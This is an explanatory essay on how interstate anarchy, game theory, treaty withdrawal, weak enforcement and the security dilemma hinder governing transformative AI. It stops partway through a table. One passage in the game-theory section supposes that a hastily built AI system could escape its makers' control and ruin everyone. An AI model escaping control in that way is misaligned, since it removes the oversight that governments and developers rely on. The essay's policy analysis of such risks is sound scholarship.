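# International anarchy and interstate competition as obstacles to governing transformative AI

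## States without a common authority

In international relations theory, anarchy means that no authority above states can enforce rules on them. It does not mean disorder, since close to two hundred states trade, exchange ambassadors and mostly leave one another's territory alone. But when two powerful states disagree about what one of them may do, no court or police force can impose a settlement on the loser. The most powerful AI systems may do harm, or confer advantage, far outside the country that builds them, and a rule meant to restrain them everywhere would depend on governments that nobody can force to comply. In *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter that surveys the field, the political scientist Allan Dafoe writes that under anarchy force is everyone's last resort, and any bargain stays open to renegotiation and threat.

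People often use "lawlessness" to describe three different situations. In the first, no rule exists. Before 1963, for example, no treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In the second, a rule is binding but nobody has the power to make states obey it. This is the usual condition of international law, and it is what "anarchy" refers to. In the third, someone breaks a rule, which also happens under governments that enforce their laws well, as burglary shows. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these situations for evidence about another. States can keep an unenforceable treaty for decades, and a single breach does not prove that the lack of an enforcer caused it.

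States have no common authority to enforce their agreements the way courts enforce an ordinary contract. If a customer refuses to pay for a finished house, the builder can sue. The court can hear the case without the customer's consent, and if the customer ignores the judgment, bailiffs can seize the money. Both sides know this when they sign, which is a large part of why the builder is willing to start work before being paid.

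Suppose two great powers have a treaty that caps the size of the AI systems either may train, and one suspects the other of exceeding the cap. The accuser can protest, or propose taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which hears a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. It can also go to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each hold a veto. If these steps fail, it can impose sanctions, leave the treaty or start training larger systems itself. Each of these options either requires the accused state's cooperation or depends on the accuser's own power.

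### Self-help, and two replies

*Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, rests on the contrast between hierarchy and anarchy. In a hierarchy, some authority can enforce rules on the other members, as a government does with its citizens. In an anarchy, no authority can do this, so members resort to self-help, each relying on its own means for security because no one has an enforceable duty to protect it. A householder who fears burglars can rely mostly on the police, but a state that fears its neighbour has to arm or find allies, who will help only as long as it is in their interest. Waltz argues that this pressure comes from the situation rather than anyone's character, so peaceable governments feel it too. His earlier book, *Man, the State, and War* (1959), treats anarchy as a permissive cause of war, meaning that wars happen because nothing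 prevents them. Scholars in this tradition, who call themselves realists, disagree about how much power a state should want. Alexander Wendt, a critic of the tradition, denies that self-help follows from anarchy.

Hedley Bull gave one of the two standard replies in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), arguing that states can form a society even without a ruler above them. They do so, he argued, when they recognise some common interests and values, accept common rules as binding and take part in common institutions. By institutions he meant long-standing practices more than formal organisations: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, the special role of the great powers, and even war, which can stop one state from dominating the rest. For example, governments on the edge of war still generally respect diplomatic immunity and let each other's ambassadors go home, since each has ambassadors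 of its own abroad.

Robert Keohane's reply requires weaker assumptions than Bull's. According to *The primary institutions of international society*, Bull's tradition, the English school, has concentrated on common interests and shared values, while Keohane's deals with self-interested actors who cooperate by calculation, usually on one issue at a time, such as fishing, shipping, trade or arms control.

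Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Under harmony, each government does what suits it and happens to help the others, so they don't need to talk. Under discord, governments see one another's policies as obstacles and hold each other responsible. Cooperation occurs when governments that would otherwise be in discord adjust their policies to one another, often under threats as well as promises. It therefore presupposes actual or potential conflict. Keohane quotes and accepts Waltz's remark that anarchy brings no automatic harmony, but points out that this does not determine whether states can cooperate.

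*The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) explains how institutions can help states cooperate without a common authority. Keohane and Martin agree with realists that states are egoists, that no hierarchy enforces their agreements, and that cooperation is likely only where states have significant interests in common. They argue that institutions help chiefly by supplying information. A government that knows little about a rival's intentions has reason to plan for the worst, so it gives up policies that would do better on average to avoid a terrible outcome. With better information, it can plan for something closer to the likely case. Institutions also make bargaining easier, give states an obvious set of terms to converge on, and help them respond in kind to each other's good or bad conduct.

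The realist John Mearsheimer had written that institutions have minimal influence on what states do. Keohane and Martin replied by citing his 1990 forecast that NATO might well dissolve once the Soviet threat had gone; five years later the alliance was expanding. This counts against his forecast, but it is weaker evidence about how institutions affect rivals, because NATO joins states that are already friends. Mearsheimer could also answer that the alliance had only ever reflected the balance of power. Keohane and Martin make the fairly modest claim that institutions make a difference in combination with power and interest, not in spite of them. Keohane also holds that states find it easier to maintain an institution than to found one, and that the main postwar economic institutions began under American predominance. Institutions to restrain the most powerful AI would mostly still have to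 be founded, and no single state is as far ahead of the rest as the United States was then.

### The technology and its builders

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and on power would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Dafoe cites Holden Karnofsky's definition, which also allows comparison with the agricultural revolution, and gives another of his own based on radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Because these definitions concern effects, a system could meet them without being smarter than people at everything, if enough businesses and armies came to depend on it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work, a sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Such a system would almost certainly be transformative.

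Firms are the most likely builders of either, and most of these firms are in the United States, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or in China, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The firms are part of a hierarchy, since the US government can pass a law that binds OpenAI and the Chinese government can give orders to DeepSeek. Relations between the two governments are anarchic because no higher authority can bind them in this way.

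The lack of a common authority matters more because the effects of AI cross borders. Dafoe analyses these effects as externalities, the effects that one party's actions have on others as a by-product. With self-driving cars, the main externality falls on other road users, and a national traffic regulator already has roughly the right territory and powers to deal with it. No national regulator has the reach to deal with the externalities of powerful AI. A system built for cyber operations and deployed at scale could behave in ways its owners did not intend and cause damage well beyond its target. Software is also hard to contain. An employee or a thief can take the files, and sometimes just knowing that something can be done speeds up a competitor. Even AI that works as intended shifts power between countries, because those that use such a general-purpose technology gain wealth and strength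 relative to those that do not. A government can therefore have a strong interest in how a foreign company trains its models but no authority over that company.

### Two games

Whether two governments in this position can restrain themselves depends partly on what each of them wants. Game theory can express these preferences compactly. In a simple game, two states, A and B, each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing the other's choice. Each outcome has a number for each state, and a higher number means that the state prefers that outcome more.

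In a prisoner's dilemma, each state most prefers to race while the other holds back (4), followed by mutual restraint (3), a mutual race (2), and holding back alone (1). In each cell below, State A's number comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice (game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium). Mutual restraint, at the top left, is unstable because A could move from 3 to 4 by racing. The top right is unstable because A, restraining alone, could move from 1 to 2 by racing, and the bottom left is unstable because B could do the same. Mutual racing is the only stable outcome, since a state that stopped racing alone would drop from 2 to 1. Both states get 2 there, although both would prefer the 3 they would get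 from mutual restraint.

The trust dilemma exchanges the top two values. Now each state likes mutual restraint best of all (4), and racing alone comes second (3).

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is stable because a state that starts to race falls from 4 to 3. A mutual race is also stable, because whichever state stops first falls from 2 to 1. If only one state races, the outcome is unstable, since the other can improve from 1 to 2 by racing too. The states can therefore get stuck in a mutual race, the worse of the two stable outcomes, even though neither would gain from exploiting the other. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

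In a trust dilemma, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the numbers measure value rather than just rank outcomes, and *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain, then restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If being left behind would be a disaster, A needs to be more confident in B. With a payoff of −4 instead of 1 for restraining alone, *p* must be above six-sevenths, or about 86 per cent. A government that plans for the worst in effect sets *p* at zero and races. The information that Keohane and Martin have in mind can help a great deal, since it can raise *p* when the other side does intend to hold back.

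In the prisoner's dilemma, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* for restraint and 2 + 2*p* for racing, where *p* is the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. Racing is better by one point whatever A believes about B, so reassurance alone does not change A's best choice. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing or the prospect of losing cooperation in later rounds.

Which table describes AI depends on what governments believe about the technology. A government that expects the lone racer to win lasting dominance at a tolerable risk will rank the outcomes as in the first table. One that thinks a hastily built system could escape its makers' control and ruin everyone, including the winner, has reason to rank them as in the second. The two governments may disagree, and neither can be sure what the other believes.

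### Relative and absolute gains

Both tables show only what each state gets for itself. Realists object that under anarchy a state must also watch what its rival gets, because the rival may later turn its extra wealth into weapons. Suppose states A and B each have an economy of 100, and a joint AI programme would raise A's to 120 and B's to 140. A would gain 20 in absolute terms, so by that measure it should sign, but it would lose in relative terms because its economy, now equal to B's, would become a seventh smaller than B's.

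Joseph Grieco, a realist, expressed this attitude as a formula in 1988: *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*). *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between them. For A, the programme is worth 20 − 20*k*. That is the full 20 if A doesn't mind the gap (*k* = 0) and nothing if *k* is 1. If *k* is above 1, A refuses the programme even though it would make A a fifth richer.

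Applying the same formula to the trust dilemma can change the game itself. When both states make the same choice there is no gap, so mutual restraint still scores 4 and a mutual race 2. A lone racer gets 3 + 2*k*, which is more than 4 once *k* exceeds one half, and a lone restrainer gets 1 − 2*k*. The outcomes then rank as they do in a prisoner's dilemma, so two governments that both prefer mutual restraint on its own merits can have a reason to race simply because each minds falling behind.

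Keohane and Martin argue that *k* varies a great deal, depending on the number of major states and whether military technology favours attack or defence. They cite Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains should have little effect on cooperation when the absolute gains are substantial or when more than two states are involved. They add that institutions can ease concern about relative gains by showing how the gains are divided, for example by disclosing alliance members' military spending.

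For AI, these conditions have opposite implications. Two countries are well ahead of the others, which is close to the one case where Snidal's second condition does not help. The absolute gains do look substantial, since Dafoe reports that most economists expect AI to produce enough to make everyone better off. But he also counts AI among the technologies a country must master to remain a great power, and a government that agrees will pay close attention to its rival's share of the gains.

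## How treaties bind states, and how well they have held

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codified most of the rules on how states make and end treaties. Under those rules, a state can decline to join a treaty, qualify its commitments, or leave, and a treaty to limit AI could fail in any of these ways.

### From signature to exit

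Signing a treaty obliges a state only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty's own obligations start once the state has ratified it, which means formally accepting it as binding, and enough other states have done the same. Ratification often depends on domestic politics. An American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and in 1999 the Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier. That treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a US diplomat accused China of secret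 nuclear tests, which the treaty would ban.

A state can also ratify with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, but where no court has jurisdiction, the other parties must judge compatibility themselves. Some treaties prohibit reservations, though a government can still get much the same effect through its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its articles, but the US law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

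If one party to a bilateral treaty repudiates it, or violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other may suspend or end it. This is a weak remedy when the treaty limits arms, because the injured state wanted to limit the other side's arms and the remedy only frees it to build up its own. The injured state usually also has to decide for itself whether a breach has occurred, and the accused state usually denies it.

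A state can often leave a treaty without any party having breached it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the Vienna Convention's rules on withdrawal, which look fairly strict. A state may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Changed circumstances justify withdrawal only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do.

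Negotiators of arms control treaties nearly always include an exit, because fewer governments would join a treaty they could never leave. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a party can leave after three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. That is rather short notice. Finke notes that even four months falls at only the 28th percentile among 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. Finke also surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specified when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its goal. Their exit provisions mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

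### Courts, the veto and countermeasures

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both consent. They can do so in three main ways, according to the court's leaflet *The Court at a Glance* (2023). They can submit a particular dispute by special agreement. They may already have joined one of the more than 300 treaties with a clause that sends disputes to the court. Or each may have made a standing declaration that accepts the court's jurisdiction against any other state with a similar declaration. In 2023, 73 states had such declarations in force, some of which excluded whole categories of dispute. States can also withdraw their declarations, and the United Nations Treaty Collection lists Brazil and Colombia among those whose declarations have lapsed or ended.

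Britain is the only one of the Security Council's five permanent members with a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Russia never made one, and China, France and the United States have ended theirs. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Six of them had not accepted the court's jurisdiction and declined to appear. The court dismissed the other three cases in 2016, the one against Britain by the president's casting vote after the judges split eight to eight. Britain then amended its declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members also consent and take part.

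Consent does not guarantee compliance either. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the mining of its harbours and American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in a 1946 declaration that required six months' notice to end. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States tried to exclude Central American disputes with immediate effect. The judges held it to the six months, so it stopped taking part in the case and later withdrew the declaration. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had violated customary international law, ordered it to stop and found that it owed reparations, but the United States ignored the judgment.

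The UN Charter lets the winner of a case go to the Security Council if the loser ignores the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and in October 1986 eleven of the council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, but the United States vetoed it. In the same month President Reagan signed into law another $100 million in aid to the contras. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid the reparations.

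The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member has to apply, or authorise force, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. It cannot do either to a permanent member or to a state that a permanent member chooses to protect. A weak country without such protection therefore lives under something a little like hierarchy, while relations among the United States, China and Russia remain anarchic.

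International law allows a state injured by another state's breach to respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending an obligation it owes to that state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to comply, its response must be proportionate to the injury and end when the breach does, and it may not use force. In 1978, France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris. The United States prepared to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles in response, and arbitrators later held that it had been entitled to do so.

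Countermeasures are a form of self-help, subject to legal conditions. They work best when each side has something the other wants, and are less useful to a small country facing a large one. If one state exceeds a cap on the size of AI systems, the most obvious reply in kind is to exceed it too, which adds to the danger the cap was meant to reduce. Withholding trade would avoid this problem, provided the injured state sells something the other cannot easily replace.

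### What a good compliance record proves

States still keep most of their international obligations most of the time. The American lawyer Louis Henkin made this point in *How Nations Behave* (1968), and few scholars dispute it as a description. For example, airliners cross borders every day under agreed rules, and embassies stay open.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes explained why states usually comply with treaties in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995). Governments negotiate treaties that serve their interests, and following an existing rule takes officials less effort than recalculating the national interest each time. Officials also have to justify their conduct to other governments, and dislike being unable to do so. The Chayeses argued that when states fall short, it is more often because the wording is vague, they lack money or skilled staff, or change takes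 time than because they decided to cheat. Fining a government that cannot inspect its own factories does not give it the means to inspect them. The Chayeses therefore favoured clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help over sanctions, which states seldom use and which also hurt the states that impose them.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance is high largely because most treaties are shallow, meaning that they require little that states would not have done anyway. Suppose no company plans to use more than 10 units of computing power to train an AI system next year. A treaty that caps training at 20 units would have perfect compliance and no effect. A cap of 5 would have a large effect, but each government could gain by letting its own firms exceed it. They argued that deeper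 restraints create a larger temptation to cheat and therefore need stronger punishment to offset it.

The history of trade fits this fairly well. For decades, the loser of a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Governments ended this veto as they took on deeper commitments, and since 1995 the World Trade Organization has had a procedure that the loser cannot block alone. But this court-like system still depended on powerful members. The United States refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can now stall the ruling by appealing it.

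Compliance rates cannot settle whether treaties bind states, because states choose which treaties to join. Members of the International Monetary Fund can promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, and Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that made this promise tended to keep it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of them would have done so anyway, so the treaty screened states more than it constrained them. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins agreed that this selection bias is a problem but argued that a treaty can do both. They also objected to the statistical assumptions behind von Stein's estimates.

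### A synthesis of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2022) pooled the quantitative research on what treaties achieve. It examined whether treaties changed the outcomes they were meant to change, because states can comply perfectly with a treaty that requires little of them. The team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations, as Steven Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported results in enough detail to combine statistically, his co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. Because the studies measured different things, from child labour to trade flows, the team converted the results to Z-statistics,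 which express an estimated effect relative to its uncertainty.

The team found that treaties consistently produced their intended effects in only one of six fields, trade and finance. It found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some results were the opposite of those intended. For example, evaluations linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may have gained diplomatic credit for signing while facing few consequences for what they did afterwards.

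The researchers also compared four treaty features: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement meant a specific sanction, such as a financial penalty or expulsion, that a court, committee or other authority could apply. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it, perhaps because a government that loses business from a partner's cheating can close its own market in return.

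This supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom and counts against the hope that openness will be enough. The treaty features that supply information made no detectable difference here, although Keohane and Martin hold that institutions help chiefly by supplying it. The timing of the effects is closer to what the Chayeses would expect. Studies found the largest effects around signature, much smaller ones from ratification and none from a treaty's entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing, with the contact and publicity they involve, may have more effect than the later legal obligation. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also did better. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries, which is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement that starts with two or three.

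The synthesis is weak evidence about security treaties, though. It included only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out every bilateral nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for a review of effects on health and the social conditions that influence it. Those conditions included armed conflict, but missile numbers and crises that never happened are hard to fit into such a review. Hoffman and colleagues also expected to find no randomised trials, since nobody can assign treaties to countries at random. That makes the finding on enforcement harder to interpret, because the governments most willing to accept penalties may be those that already intend to comply. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that a lack of measured effects can reflect a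 lack of good studies.

### The record of particular treaties

The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. The convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and a state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government had helped to negotiate the ban, but between signing and ratifying it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that went on to employ tens of thousands of people and did much of its work on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin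 admitted to the programme in 1992.

An enforcer would not have helped much here unless it could also detect the secret programme, which other governments did not know about. Some Soviet scientists later said that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. The convention still has no workable way to check compliance, which *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* describes as a critical vulnerability. The difficulty is partly technical, because the same materials and research serve both medicine and weapons.

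North Korea's violation of the NPT was detected much sooner. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has not changed what North Korea can do. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, which made the country poorer but did not make it disarm. Detection worked, the law was fairly clear and the great powers agreed on penalties for a time, but a poor state that was determined to get the bomb still got it.

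The NPT's wider record is much better. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Three of them, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. Nobody knows how much of this restraint is due to the NPT, because American protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build nuclear weapons, and many others did not want them.

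The United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty without accusing Russia of cheating. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, on the theory that a well-defended country might be tempted to strike first. It had survived a Soviet violation, a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk that the Soviet government admitted in 1989 was illegal and agreed to dismantle. In December 2001 President Bush gave the required six months' notice because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia objected but had no legal means to stop him. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms treaty that had never taken effect.

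The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is harder to dismiss as shallow, because under it the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. Downs and his colleagues could reply that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted cuts anyway. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied while making accusations of its own. Five years of argument did not resolve the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019, partly because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built large numbers of the missiles that the two parties had given up. Within three weeks of the treaty's end, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

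New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two governments had already used. Its expiry left them without binding caps on their arsenals for the first time in over half a century.

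Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called the idea good, but Washington never formally answered, according to Fakti.bg (2026), in *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva*. The Russian foreign ministry then said that both sides were free to choose their next steps, and promised to act responsibly. Negotiators had agreed in Abu Dhabi that talks should start quickly, and American and Russian officials met in Geneva later that month. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. Peskov expected the talks to take a long time.

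As with the INF Treaty, the main obstacle to the next agreement is that Washington wants China to join. China has little reason to accept limits now because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). When the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no negotiations on reductions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would force countries to comply with the declaration. The three strongest military powers also used the summit to defend the principle that courts need their permission. Daily Sabah's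 *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reports that the text emphasised state consent and criticised the International Criminal Court, which has a warrant out for Putin's arrest.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a treaty that worked. Its parties, which now include every member of the United Nations, have phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, so a state that stayed out would have lost suppliers and customers. Richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. Monitoring is unusually easy because the gases mix into the atmosphere and anyone can sample the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern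 China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. The case illustrates the Chayeses' argument very well, since the violators were firms and the government, once embarrassed, had good reason to deal with them.

Protecting the ozone layer was also a much easier problem than arms control. An American government analysis in the 1980s estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would cost about $21 billion and yield benefits of well over a trillion dollars, mostly from avoided skin cancers, even if the United States acted alone. A country with those payoffs does best to restrain itself whatever others do, so it faces neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma. AI would resemble this case only if a government concluded that holding back was worth it even while its rival raced ahead.

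### How far nuclear precedents apply to AI

Much of this record concerns nuclear weapons, and the comparison with AI is popular but contested. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics point out that nuclear weapons have a narrow military purpose, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Nuclear weapons also require physical materials that inspectors can weigh, while software is easy to copy and hard to detect. States controlled nuclear technology from early on, but private firms lead in AI. The danger of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima, while governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

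These differences weaken some lessons more than others. Great powers can refuse a court's jurisdiction, veto enforcement and withdraw on a few months' notice whatever the treaty is about. Any country that stayed outside an AI agreement and caught up could also cause the kind of trouble that China's absence caused for the INF Treaty and New START. Lessons about checking compliance depend much more on the technology. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not what a data centre is training. In this respect AI looks closer to biology, where the same equipment serves legal and illegal work. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, still argues that checks could become about as manageable as those in nuclear arms control if they concentrate on the specialised chips that AI needs. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but they note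 that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that anyone who obtains a trained model can run it without repeating the training.

Private ownership is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds. International inspectors already visit privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and member governments have passed laws requiring the owners to let them in.

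Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where policies do not transfer. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for describing rivalry, examples of what to avoid, and evidence that governments have at times considered very ambitious ideas, such as the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. A policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI is also informative, if researchers can explain the difference. This seems right, although it is a modest defence, and the studies in her review acknowledge that historical events cannot be rerun. With only one Cold War to study, it is hard to tell how much its peaceful end owed to treaties and how much to luck.

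The nuclear comparison is probably most useful on timing. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. Finke likewise thinks states accepted inspectors on their territory because they strongly believed in the danger, and cites Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. If AI treaties require similar conviction, a serious one may have to wait until both the United States and China believe that an uncontrolled race could ruin them. It may take a near-disaster to convince them, since the first big nuclear agreements followed one.

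Finally, AI changes much faster than the weapons covered by nuclear treaties. New START could keep the same warhead limit throughout its term because a warhead counted the same in 2026 as in 2010. Finke points out that a fixed limit on computing power would not stop AI from improving, because better methods and data get more out of the same chips. A limit that took years to negotiate and ratify could be obsolete by the time it took effect. The Montreal Protocol is a better model for updating limits than any nuclear treaty. If its parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten controls on chemicals already on its list, and the change binds every member without new ratification. The great powers accepted this arrangement for refrigerants and aerosol sprays but have never accepted anything like it for their weapons.

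## The security dilemma in AI competition

A state that cannot rely on a treaty or a court to restrain its rival has to provide for its own safety, and doing so can frighten the rival. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. One state's efforts to become safer make another less safe and provoke a response, so both may end up spending more and feeling more exposed than before. Herz blamed the lack of a common authority, while the British historian Herbert Butterfield, who described much the same problem at about the same time, blamed human fear and sinfulness. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis worked out when the problem is severe and when states can live with it.

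Suppose two governments, A and B, each want only to be left alone. A cannot know what B wants, or what its next leaders will want, so it builds a large AI programme to protect its networks and help its armed forces plan against an attack. B can see the new capacity but cannot tell what it is for. The same systems could help A attack, so B expands its own programme. A knows its first step was defensive and tends to assume B knows this too, so it sees B's expansion as unprovoked and hostile, and builds more. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that a government knows whether it is arming to attack or to defend itself, but no one else can tell.

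Jervis called this the spiral model. He contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which the rival wants to expand and only firmness will stop it. The two models imply opposite policies, because reassurance calms a frightened state but encourages a predatory one. Few scholars think a security dilemma explains the war with Nazi Germany, since Hitler would have wanted conquest however safe Germany was. Much of the argument about AI is about which model describes the United States and China.

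### Jervis's four worlds

In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offence–defence balance, or how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. This balance affects arms races because it determines whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. It also affects crises, because a state that would do much better by striking first has a reason not to wait.

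Whether two states can both be safe depends on the balance between offense and defense. Let *r* be the number of attacking units it takes to beat one defending unit. State A is safe if state B has fewer than *r* units for each of A's, and vice versa. If *r* is 3, both are safe as long as neither has three times as many units as the other, so the exact numbers matter little. If *r* is 0.8, then to be safe, each state needs more than 1.25 units for every one the other has. Both can't have that, so any arsenal that makes one state safe endangers the other.

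The other variable is whether states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is greedy, the term the political scientist Charles Glaser uses for a state that would expand even if it were secure. If greedy states always build big AI programmes and nervous states build them four times out of five, seeing B build one raises A's estimate only to about 24 per cent. A has learned almost nothing about B's intentions, while B's capacity to do harm has grown. Now suppose B must choose between a plainly offensive programme and a plainly defensive one. If greedy states choose the offensive kind nine times in ten and nervous states once in ten, A's estimate would rise to 69 per cent after an offensive choice and fall below 3 per cent after a defensive one.

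Combining the two variables gives four worlds, shown here with a place for each of the main kinds of AI capability.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
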